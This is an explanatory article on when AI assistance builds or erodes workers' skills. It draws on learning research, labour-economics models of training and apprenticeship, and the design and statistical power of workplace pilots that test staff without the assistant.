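# AI assistance and human skill: when explained help builds competence and when it erodes it

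## Finishing a task and learning to do it

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and returns text, code, calculations or advice. People at work mostly use one to finish tasks. After some months of this help, one worker may understand the job better, while another may no longer be able to do parts of it alone. Educational psychologists were studying how help affects learning long before chatbots existed, and most of the terms below come from their work with teachers, human tutors and teaching software.

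### One request, four kinds of help

Suppose an analyst has January sales for eight regions in cells B2 to B9 of a spreadsheet, with the total in B10. She wants each region's share of the total in column C. She types `=B2/B10` in C2, and it works, but when she copies it down the column, every row below the first shows a division error. She asks an AI assistant for a formula that works.

The assistant could give a direct answer, which supplies the finished solution or the next step, by returning `=B2/$B$10`. A hint would leave her to finish the reasoning, for example by suggesting that she click on C3 and see which cell the formula now divides by. A worked example would give her a finished solution to study, perhaps a column of prices converted at an exchange rate in cell E1, with the formula `=A2*$E$1` and a note explaining each part.

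Or the assistant could explain why her own formula broke. A spreadsheet program treats a plain reference to B10 as a direction, "one column left and eight rows down", so the copy in C3 points to B11, which is empty. The dollar signs turn the direction into a fixed address. This is a principle-based explanation, one that covers why something happens or works as well as what to do next.

AI replies often combine an answer with an explanation, such as a formula followed by a paragraph explaining it. A user in a hurry can copy the formula and skip the paragraph.

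With any of these replies, the analyst might finish the January report on time, but the replies lead to different results in February. She enters the new figures in column D, with their total in D10, and copies the share formula from column C into column E. If she pasted the direct answer in January, the formula in E2 is `=D2/$B$10`, which divides February's sales by January's total. No error message appears, but if sales grew by 12 percent, the regional shares add up to 112 percent. An analyst who understood what each dollar sign does could have locked only the row, with `=B2/B$10`, and the February shares would have been correct.

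### Assisted performance and competence

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the assistant is available. Competence is what the person can do without it, including on new problems. Measuring competence requires testing the person without the assistant.

Psychologists made a similar distinction decades ago. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review experiments on memory and physical skills, and distinguish learning, the lasting change that lets people retain and reuse what they practised, from performance, which is what an instructor can observe during practice. Either can change without the other. Their example of hidden learning is a newcomer to a city who learns the route to work by taking the bus every day, though nobody can tell until the newcomer has to drive. Performance can also improve with little learning. Drilling one thing repeatedly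 usually improves results within the session, but spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term retention. In some experiments, the conditions that produced the most errors during practice also produced the most learning. People tend to take smooth practice as a sign that they are learning, and may then prefer the worse method. The analyst could likewise take her on-time reports as a sign that she has become good with spreadsheets.

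This invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Analysts in four teams take a spreadsheet test alone, work for three months, and then take a comparable test, again alone. Both tests are marked out of 100.

| Team | Alone, at the start | Quality of work during the three months | Alone, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with an assistant | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| B, with an assistant | 50 | 90 | 50 |
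| C, with an assistant | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| D, no assistant | 50 | 55 | 60 |

Team A's competence rose, B's stayed level and C's fell, although a manager who saw only the middle column would think all three had benefited equally. People also learn from ordinary work, and Team D gained ten points by struggling along unaided. Team B lost no skill, but it missed that gain. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in organizations, repeats two existing terms for these outcomes: "never-skilling" is the failure to acquire a basic skill during training, and deskilling is the loss of a skill. Team C is a case of deskilling, while Team B is closer to never-skilling, which is easy to miss because no score has gone down.

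Studies usually report such gaps as effect sizes, written as d or as a number of standard deviations (SD). An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If individual marks on the final test have a spread of 20 points and Team B averages 10 points less than Team D, the effect is −0.5.

A large effect size is weak evidence of competence if people were tested while using the assistant. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticise their own field on this point. They cite a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 experiments on ChatGPT and similar tools in schools and universities. It was meant to measure "student learning" but reported an effect of about 0.7 on "academic performance". Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects immediate success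 at the task, and they ask for tests of retention and transfer instead. A buyer could reasonably ask the same of a vendor who quotes productivity figures as proof that staff are learning.

Assisted performance still matters. Riva and colleagues treat the capability of people and AI working together as a separate thing to measure, and they note that handing over part of a task can extend what a person can do overall. They worry about delegation that systematically replaces the exercise of a skill. In the short run, its output can look just like that of delegation that leaves the skill intact. They suggest imagining that the assistant stopped working for a week and asking whether the teams would do as well as they did before they had it.

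### Two opposed predictions

Help that comes with an explanation might build understanding that people carry over to new problems, or it might take away the effort people learn from and leave them dependent.

The hopeful prediction rests on the idea of a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system produces its effects. Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, studied how people learn to run a simple control panel, and used the term for knowledge of how the device works inside. Someone who has only a procedure can repeat it. Someone with a mental model can work out a procedure for a case that nobody demonstrated, and can reason backwards from a fault to its cause. In those experiments, as Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, sums them up, people who understood the device learned and inferred how to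 operate it much more efficiently than people who did not. (Later experiments on teaching principles have had more mixed results.)

The benefit of learning to do a task is transfer, which the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. Near transfer is to a similar problem, and far transfer is to a very different one. For the analyst, February's sheet would be near transfer. Far transfer would be fixing a web page whose links all break when she moves it to another folder. Like the references in her spreadsheet, those links are relative to their location, and fixed addresses would solve the problem. Remembering only "put dollar signs in" would not help her work that out. CSUN's *Learning and Transfer*, a teaching summary of the council's chapter, gives an example from biology. Students who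 have only memorised facts about arteries have little to go on when asked whether an artificial artery would need to be elastic, but students who have organised those facts around how structure relates to function can reason towards an answer.

One worry is that AI assistance erodes skill by taking away practice. People acquire a skill by doing its difficult steps, and they miss that practice when an assistant does those steps for them. Someone who practises less may then be able to do less alone and ask for help sooner the next time, until they cannot do the task without the assistant or no longer try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) compare the assistant with a mentor whose student keeps coming back with another coding problem. A good mentor eventually sees that the student is learning to rely on help, and changes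 the kind of help or declines to give it. Current assistants hardly ever decline for that reason. Liu and colleagues suspect that motivation suffers as well as skill, because people who get used to instant answers lose the experience of working through a difficulty. In their online experiments with short arithmetic and reading tasks, people who had used an assistant for some minutes and then lost it solved fewer problems than people who had never had one.

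The two sides hardly disagree about direct answers, since both expect a pasted formula to teach little. They disagree about explanations. Someone with the worried view can object that an explanation is also thinking already done for the user. The analyst reads about directions and addresses and finds it clear, but she still hasn't worked anything out herself. The hopeful reply is that much of the effort she was spared was worthless, since an hour of trying dollar signs in random places would have taught her very little about references. The disagreement depends on which part of the effort teaches, and whether users still do that part when they are given an explanation.

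*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time and did better on tests without it, both immediately and a week later. These results contrast with those of Liu and colleagues, and together the two studies rule out the strong predictions that AI help always teaches or always erodes skill. Riva and colleagues list "substitution of practice" and "scaffolding" (support for a learner's own effort) as separate mechanisms that the same technology can trigger, depending on its design and how people use it. They also note that most of the evidence on individuals covers minutes to weeks, which is a short time to observe the loss of a professional skill.

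### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven, who worked on computer tutors, named the designer's version of this problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor has to choose at each moment between giving information and withholding it. Learners who get too little help waste effort on dead ends or give up, while too much help replaces the effort that would have taught them something. Koedinger and Aleven propose breaking assistance down into dimensions and finding the best level on each for a given teaching goal and a given state of the student's knowledge. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* page quotes their view that the dilemma "will not be resolved by determining which side is right".

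The hint about clicking on C3 shows why the second condition matters. An analyst who used dollar signs last year and forgot them will remember when she sees B11 in the formula. If she has never heard that references shift, seeing B11 won't help her, and she needs the explanation or the worked example. If she then meets the same problem several times, the help she needed in January will be too much by April. Teachers handle this by fading, or reducing help step by step as the learner becomes more able. An assistant can do this only if it has a record or estimate of what the user can already do.

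A tutor wants the student to learn, but an employer usually wants the report delivered. At work, somebody therefore has to decide whether a skill is worth an hour of productive struggle.

Language models seem to help too much by default. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had several models watch a simulated student reason through a problem and decide whether and when to step in. Human volunteers also played the teacher on a set of brain teasers. On those, the models stepped in earlier and more often than the volunteers, and tended to give complete solutions where the volunteers gave hints. The student was also a language model, so the study is evidence about how the assistants behave, not about what a human learner would have lost.

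### What the user is asking for

The dilemma concerns the helper's choices, but the person asking has a purpose too. In the 1980s, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall sorted requests for help by that purpose. Executive help-seeking means wanting someone else to solve the problem or reach the goal for you. Instrumental help-seeking means asking for only the amount and kind of help you need to continue alone. "Give me the formula" is usually executive, and "Why does it divide by the wrong cell from the second row on?" is usually instrumental. The wording is an imperfect guide, though, because the definition depends on what the person intends.

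Nelson-Le Gall (1985), *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, uses the distinction to correct the view of earlier psychologists, who had counted requests for help as a sign of dependence and immaturity. Nelson-Le Gall argued that asking can be one way people become independent, and that not asking can also do harm, as when someone persists for a long time with a method that cannot work. Her review is mostly about schoolchildren, but she extends the point to adults, such as a newcomer to a job who asks experienced colleagues how things are done, or an apprentice with a mentor. She adds that a person has to know enough to see what is missing before they can ask a useful question. Complete beginners are therefore badly placed to ask for the help that would teach them most, which matters for any assistant that waits for questions.

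Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found some evidence of the same distinction among adults who solved board-game puzzles with a general-purpose assistant. Those who asked outright for the solution tended to play worse afterwards without the assistant, while those who reasoned aloud in the chat tended to play better. People also tended to play better later if the assistant had explained the position, and worse if it had given them the next move. These correlations are modest, and people who understood the game more quickly may also have talked to the assistant differently.

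Nelson-Le Gall grants that some problems call for executive requests, and sees the danger in continued reliance on others for more help than one needs. An analyst who has to format a chart once a year loses very little by having the assistant do it every time. She has more to lose if she relies on it for the regional figures she signs off each month, because she is the one who should notice that February's shares add up to 112 percent.

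## Deciding which skills are worth keeping

The yearly chart and the monthly regional figures differ in how often the analyst does them and in how serious a mistake would be. Those two things largely determine whether she should learn a task or only get it done. The decision also depends on how often the assistant will be unavailable or wrong, and on whether she will still have the skill when that happens.

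### A rule for one skill

As a rough rule, learning pays if its extra cost now is less than

The expected benefit of trying to keep a skill is the chance of retaining it, multiplied by the number of future tasks that call for it, the share of those tasks in which the assistant is absent or wrong, and the loss that competence avoids each time.

The rule and the numbers in this table are only illustrations. In the table, learning about spreadsheet references takes the analyst 30 minutes longer than pasting the formula.

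| Case | Chance of retaining | Future tasks | Assistant absent or wrong | Loss avoided each time | Expected benefit | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable assistant | 0.6 | 100 | 5% | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| More reliable assistant | 0.6 | 100 | 2% | 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Rare but expensive failures | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5% | 10 hours | 180 minutes | 30 minutes |

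Learning the skill saves more time than it takes in the top row but not in the middle one, and the break-even point is a failure share of 2.5 percent. In the bottom row the assistant fails only once in 200 tasks, but each failure takes up ten hours, perhaps because a wrong total has already gone to the board.

An employer can estimate the failure share by checking a sample of the assistant's past work, and retention by giving workers an unaided test some weeks after the training. The employer has to guess how many future tasks the job will involve.

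Deciding whether a skill is worth keeping should count only the time that learning adds to doing the task, which is sometimes close to zero. In one company, an AI assistant raised the number of issues that customer-support agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Riva and colleagues note that the agents kept part of this gain during outages, so they had apparently learned something from their ordinary work.

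### When the assistant is rarely wrong

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of the new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. Their job is moving from writing code to directing and reviewing it.

For much of this work, the case for letting skills go is strong. If an assistant fails in one task out of a hundred, and a colleague or another assistant can fill the gap, few half-hour lessons will be worth the time. Practising on live work also produces worse results once AI does the work better. In one evaluation that Riva and colleagues describe, workers in the bottom quarter for skill beat an AI agent working alone in only 27 percent of comparisons, against 74 percent for the top quarter. The evaluators ranked the workers on those same results, which probably exaggerates the contrast.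 People have also given up skills before without much regret. One example is using a library's card catalogue, which a reader mentions learning to do in a comment on *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent.

Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how much of an AI-assisted task to route through a worker whose output is worse than the AI's. Involving her lowers output today, so the firm does it only for the skill she will have later. They distinguish capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, from reliability, which is how often it works. If the worker can't change employers, the value of her skill as a fallback depends only on reliability. If a new version of an assistant writes better reports but is unavailable just as often, the case for keeping the skill doesn't change.

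A more reliable AI also makes a skill harder to keep, because the worker gets less practice. In the model, her skill holds steady only if she takes part in a share γ/(φπ + γ) of the work, where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes. With the rates from one of the paper's numerical examples (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), that share is 63 percent if the AI fails 35 percent of the time, and 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. A firm that would have to involve people in nine-tenths of the work to preserve a skill will usually prefer to lose it, unless they can practise more cheaply away from live work.

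### Checking needs skill too

In that model, everybody can see when the AI has failed, and the worker steps in. But assistants also return wrong output that looks right, and somebody has to notice the error.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theory of this. In the theory, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. How much people can check then limits how much AI output anyone can safely use.

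The rule should also count the time a skill saves by helping people catch the assistant's errors. Suppose an unnoticed error wastes eight hours, and a competent analyst catches 70 percent of errors while one who never learned about references catches 30 percent. Competence then saves an average of 0.4 × 480 = 192 minutes per error. Even if the assistant is wrong in only 2 percent of tasks, the expected saving over 60 tasks is about 230 minutes, far more than the half hour spent learning.

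This reply is weak where checking is easy. Anyone can see that regional shares should add up to 100 percent without knowing what a dollar sign does in a spreadsheet formula. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. The reply is much stronger where errors look plausible and are discovered late. Garicano's essay describes a "supervision threshold" between routine work that AI can do with little oversight, such as a standard non-disclosure agreement, and judgments such as spotting a subtle security hole in generated code. People below the threshold compete with AI but cannot supervise it. Because the threshold rises as AI improves, basic skill is less valuable than it used to be, though advanced skill may become more valuable.

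A firm could have a second AI do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots. They argue this but don't measure it, and the argument applies less to an automatic test that runs the code. Weak human checkers are also a problem. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, though the combination tended to help when the people outperformed the AI. The need for checking is therefore a good reason to keep deep skill in the people who sign off the work, but not to teach everyone a little of everything.

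Checking work uses different parts of a skill than producing it. An engineer who reviews code seldom has to recall exact syntax, but has to read the code and predict how it could fail. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, concludes that users need enough expertise in their field to scrutinise the tools' output. The economist Luis Rayo, in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), expects fundamental principles from several disciplines to be the most useful preparation for directing AI and judging its output. If that is right, the analyst should keep her understanding of relative and fixed cell references, but can forget where the dollar signs go in a formula.

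### Who gains and who pays

The rule adds up costs and benefits as if they all fell to one person. At work, the employer usually pays for the half hour, and the analyst takes the skill with her when she leaves.

In 1962 Gary Becker distinguished general training from firm-specific training. General training, such as learning how spreadsheet references work, makes a worker more productive at any employer. Firm-specific training, such as learning that the northern region always files its sales a week late, helps only at the present one. In a competitive labour market a firm recovers nothing from general training, because it must either raise the worker's wage to match what she is now worth or lose her to an employer who will. As Singh and colleagues summarise Becker, workers therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn, and earn the money back later.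 Firm and worker share the cost of specific training. In practice firms do pay for some general training, and Singh and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Pischke that attributes this to frictions such as compressed wages.

Workers' freedom to leave can also increase a firm's investment in their skills. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most hands-on work to the least skilled, since they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. If two firms compete for workers and pay the same wages, each can attract people by offering a job that builds skill, and the hands-on work may then go to stronger workers just below the AI's level. This happens only if workers care a good deal about what a job teaches. If they care only a little, mobility reduces the firm's investment in skill, as Becker expected.

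A firm may also lose skills it would want to keep because of who decides how much to use AI. In what Caosun and Aral call the "augmentation trap", workers end up worse off than they would be without AI because the person deciding has a shorter horizon than they do, or ignores what the skill is worth to them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this reasoning to a whole organisation. The manager sees the wages saved, but it later becomes harder for the organisation to adapt. In every calibration without apprenticeship, the saving as the manager values it is more than ten times the measurable loss. The rest of the loss isn't recorded in any account, so the manager has made no error.

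Some evidence suggests that firms will not stop training their staff. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that employers of white-collar staff became more likely to plan further training after receiving information about automation. However, these were only plans, and they included training in digital tools and AI, which may not improve the underlying professional skill.

The worker has the most to gain from learning because her future wage depends on general skill, but a deadline can tempt her to let AI do the work instead. *Humans in the Loop* describes this as a moral hazard, in which workers can use AI as a shortcut to impressive work that hides a lack of understanding.

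An AI vendor earns money from use, and a customer who has lost a skill finds it harder to stop. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people copy more successful colleagues, skill grows with practice, and reliance on AI erodes it. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, experts take up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, people go back to working alone only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below a much lower level (0.32 when skills adjust at a fifth of the rate at which people reconsider how they work). Between those two values, people keep working the way they already do. A period of low prices can therefore leave people dependent on AI after the price has gone back up. Lambiotte's model contains no vendor, but a vendor could profit from the same mechanism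 by charging little at first.

In Lambiotte's model, people learn nothing from the AI's output. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) relaxes that assumption in a related model. Learning from the output keeps skill from sinking as far under full delegation, but the low-skill state remains, and people who were better than the AI drift down towards it.

### When junior work no longer pays for training

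An old solution to Becker's problem is for juniors to exchange their labour for training. In the example from Garicano's essay, a law firm bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, and the associate accepts a lower wage than the work would justify while learning the trade. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate no longer has that work to offer in exchange for training.

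Garicano and Rayo model this bargain formally in *Training in the Age of AI*. The apprentice can't pay for training in advance or credibly promise to pay later, so the senior gains by stretching the training out. AI takes over basic tasks, which raises the level at which a novice becomes useful, and it may also make fully trained people more productive. The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.718, the apprenticeship is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

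A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Let X be an expert's yearly output and r the yearly discount rate. The apprentice earns nothing during training and X a year afterwards, but she can leave at any time and work on her own with what she has learned so far. To keep her, the senior must withhold enough knowledge that, with s years of training left, she can produce only X·e^(−rs) a year. The senior collects this output, and its present value over a training period of T years is X·T·e^(−rT). That value is highest when T = 1/r, in which case the apprentice starts out producing X/e a year.

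If AI working alone produces less than X/e, it doesn't change this path. If it produces more, the apprentice has to start at the AI's level, and the senior has less knowledge left to sell. Suppose the expert's output, X, stays the same. When the expert produces twice as much as the AI, training lasts 69 percent as long as before, and the senior still gets 94 percent of the old return. At 1.2 times, training lasts 18 percent as long and the senior gets 41 percent of the return. The return falls slowly at first and then quickly, which is consistent with the warning in *Training in the Age of AI* that below the threshold of e, further advances threaten "wholesale career collapse". An apprenticeship can survive below e if AI raises the expert's output enough. The threshold also depends on the assumptions, so a firm shouldn't treat 2.718 as a target.

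The bargain needs another source of money if juniors can't fund it. Kellogg Insight lists longer periods of low pay after training, public grants or loans, and universities that prepare students to start above the AI's level. Garicano's essay cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that learning can suffer even if every junior keeps a job. In its model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice acquires tacit knowledge, practical knowledge that nobody can fully write down, by working beside an expert, and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices can't borrow and wages can't fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. When machines take over some entry-level tasks, each top expert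 needs fewer novices. The novices they no longer take on work with weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors.

With the values Ide uses in the charts, output jumps by 68 percent when automation arrives, but growth per period falls from about 30 to about 10 percent. By the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. Total welfare also falls if people give enough weight to the future. These values are illustrative, and other assumptions reverse the result. If automation lets each top expert run many more projects, more novices may work with the best people. New kinds of work that need human labour also raise growth.

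The evidence on hiring fits Ide's account without proving it. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, with no effect on senior staff. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found a 16 percent relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other results are mixed. A Danish study, for example, found little effect on earnings. Ide's theory depends on where the displaced juniors go, which researchers have not yet tracked.

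Two studies are more directly about what juniors learn. Ide describes research at a large American company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Riva and colleagues report a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, the advantage was mostly among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average.

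### Knowledge that people share

Workers also learn from people they never meet. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system. If she also posts an explanation on a public forum, thousands of others can use it, though she gets almost nothing for writing it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this side effect. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn about their own case also add a little to the stock of general knowledge, which loses value over time because the world changes. When AI gives good advice on the particular case, people make less effort and the stock shrinks. That makes effort less useful, so people reduce it further.

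This spiral can end in a self-sustaining collapse only if a 1 percent fall in the return to effort cuts effort by more than 4 percent. If people respond less than that, some general knowledge survives, though more accurate AI still reduces it. Under a further technical condition, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. In a summary, the MIT Stone Center derives a drastic policy from the model, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

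*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on the programming forum Stack Overflow as partial support for the mechanism, but disputes that collapse follows. Nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to accept when Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's part in designing new proteins. When they extend the model to let AI generate such knowledge, the stock of it stays above zero even without human effort. The case for a cap on accuracy looks weak on this evidence.

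In the model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. An employer can apply the same idea on a small scale by having engineers who catch errors in AI-written code record why the code was wrong, where the next reviewer will find it.

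## Testing what a worker can do without the assistant

An employer who wants to preserve a skill needs to know whether the assistant builds it, and scores on assisted work don't measure that. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten classroom studies in which students learned to program with or without AI and then took an exam. When the AI group could use the tool during the exam, it scored 0.76 SD higher than the other students. When nobody could use it, the difference was −0.06 SD, indistinguishable from zero. Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the exam, and most were not randomised. Still, of the features they examined, access during the exam was the only one that explained why the results differed. Yan and colleagues cite a similar case in which AI improved the feedback students gave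 each other, but the improvement shrank once the AI was removed.

### A pilot, step by step

Suppose a firm with several hundred analysts is considering an assistant that explains its formulas. The firm gives every analyst a pretest without the assistant, perhaps ten broken spreadsheets to repair. It then randomly chooses who gets the assistant, while the others work as before. Everyone takes a second unaided test three months later and a third a month after that. The tests include some faults like those the analysts have seen at work and some that are new to them.

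Without the pretest, the firm could compare the groups at the end, but it couldn't tell a loss of skill from a failure to gain any. The firm can also use pretest scores to check whether chance has put the better analysts in one group. The two tests must be equally hard, or the change in scores will partly reflect the difference in difficulty. To guard against this, the firm can write several sets of problems and vary the order in which analysts get them.

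If analysts chose whether to have the assistant, the keenest might volunteer, and they would probably have improved anyway. Assigning the assistant by lot avoids this problem only if the firm compares everyone it offered the assistant with everyone it didn't. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a laboratory experiment with 211 undergraduates, only about 70 percent of the students who were free to use AI did so. The main results still count those who declined as part of that group, because they may differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured.

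The comparison group shows how much people would have improved without the assistant, which can be a lot. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with logic puzzles in which 75 people never used AI. They placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute at the start of a roughly hour-long session and 3.86 at the end, a 90 percent improvement that came from practice. A firm that tested only its AI users, before and after, would have credited that improvement to the assistant.

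The firm needs both unaided tests at the end. If it tests only immediately, it may mistake a fresh memory for a skill. With only the test a month later, it can't tell whether the analysts forgot the material or never learned it. The undergraduates with access to AI were 0.28 SD ahead right after studying and 0.21 SD ahead a week later. Both groups must take the same tests, because taking a test is also practice.

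New problems matter in a test because an analyst who has pasted `=B2/$B$10` many times can probably type it from memory. A sheet like February's, where only the row should be locked, would show whether she understands the formula.

The firm also needs a rule about other aids. When the assistant is down, an analyst can still read the manual or search the web, so the test might allow those while blocking AI. Someone has to check that the comparison group follows the rules, since control groups in some pilots have secretly used AI. The people who mark the answers should not know which group each answer came from.

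### How many people a pilot needs

A pilot can follow all these steps and still be too small. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in SD. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, which means a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the customary 5 percent threshold, the true effect then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives a handy rule:

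n per group ≈ 16/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD requires 16/0.25 = 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires 16/0.04 = 400. For a firm that knows how many people it has, the table gives the smallest effect it can detect.

| People per group | Effect it can detect with 80% power | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 SD | ± 0.88 SD |
| 20 | 0.89 SD | ± 0.62 SD |
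| 64 | 0.50 SD | ± 0.35 SD |
| 100 | 0.40 SD | ± 0.28 SD |
| 400 | 0.20 SD | ± 0.14 SD |

If a department splits 40 analysts into two groups of 20 and the group with the assistant finishes 0.1 SD ahead, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.7 SD. The pilot therefore can't support a claim that the assistant does no harm. To make that claim, the department would have to state in advance the largest loss it could accept, then show that the plausible range excludes any larger loss.

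Effects reported by small studies also tend to be too large. With 25 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.55 SD to be significant. If the true benefit is 0.2 SD, any significant benefit the study reports will be nearly three times the true size or more, and significant results are the most likely to reach a journal or a sales brochure. The undergraduate experiment found effects of 0.28 and 0.21 SD with roughly a hundred students per group. For effects of those sizes, the rule gives about 200 and 360 per group. A baseline test improves the precision somewhat, but the experiment still needs to be repeated with more students.

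Workplace trials also lose participants because busy people drop out. The economist David Autor and co-investigators planned for up to 350 participants when they registered the patent-lawyer experiment as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025). Of the 133 lawyers who took part, 91 completed everything, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). Drafts written with AI improved by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90, but the evidence on unaided skill is thinner. Only 24 junior lawyers took the unaided test, seven of them controls, according to a Korean-language forum summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Groups of 7 and 17 can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 SD or more, so the finding that juniors gained nothing on average is compatible with either a worthwhile gain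 or a serious loss.

A firm with few people can still improve its chance of detecting an effect. If pretest scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them roughly halves the number of people needed. Longer tests help because they measure each person more accurately. Comparing two groups instead of four also helps because it puts more people in each group. Sharing a design with other firms and pooling the results may be the only way to detect an effect of 0.2 SD.

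Dropout and team assignment also increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of participants will probably leave before the last test, the firm should recruit 80 people per group to end up with about 64. If it assigns whole teams, to stop colleagues in different groups from sharing explanations, it needs still more people because team members tend to score alike. With teams of ten and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between teams, it needs almost twice as many people as it would if it assigned them individually.

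### Logic puzzles with help at a price

Wu and colleagues followed many of these steps with a simple task. They recruited 150 American adults with at least an undergraduate degree and analysed data from 124. Each puzzle gave five clues that determined the order of six objects. Participants had two attempts, learned after the first how many objects were in the right place, and saw the solution at the end. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again for about eight minutes. Clicking the help button revealed one object's position. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and never explained anything, so the experiment tested the effect of giving direct answers one piece at a time.

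The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group of 42 had no access to help. The other two groups could choose whether, when and how often to ask for it, with 43 people paying 0.1 points per request and 39 paying 0.18. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents.

People offered cheap help requested it 6.7 times on average, against 3.3 times for those offered expensive help. Between the first phase and the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. That order is what one would expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in improvement between cheap help and none, pass only a lenient statistical test (one-sided at the 10 percent level), and with about 41 people per group,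 only effects above 0.6 SD can be reliably detected. The groups differed more clearly in speed in the last phase. All three were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those without help and 87 for those offered expensive help.

The exclusions are a weakness. Wu and colleagues removed eight people because their own account of whether they had used AI contradicted the logs. That check applied only to the groups with access to AI, so it could have made those groups differ from the control group. (Selective exclusion is also a concern in Liu and colleagues' experiments with fractions.)

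Of the 82 people with access, 49 asked for help at least once. In the last phase, those 49 averaged 3.42 objects placed per minute, while everyone who had used no help averaged 3.86. This comparison can't show that asking for help caused the slower pace, since people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask.

Wu and colleagues also used each person's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance in the last. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used help and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. Because the researchers fitted a single line to everybody, errors in one direction had to balance errors in the other. The meaningful result is that users scored 0.37 objects per minute lower in the last phase than non-users with the same middle-phase performance, a gap of about a tenth of a typical final score. A manager who ranks staff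 by their assisted output would similarly overrate the users.

Speed and accuracy are imperfect signs of skill, because a person can slow down to be more careful. The researchers therefore built a model that treats both as noisy readings of a hidden, or latent, ability. The model estimates each person's ability before and after the middle phase, and relates the change to their starting ability and their "solo share", the fraction of puzzle time they spent working before asking for help. Somebody who never asked has a solo share of 100 percent.

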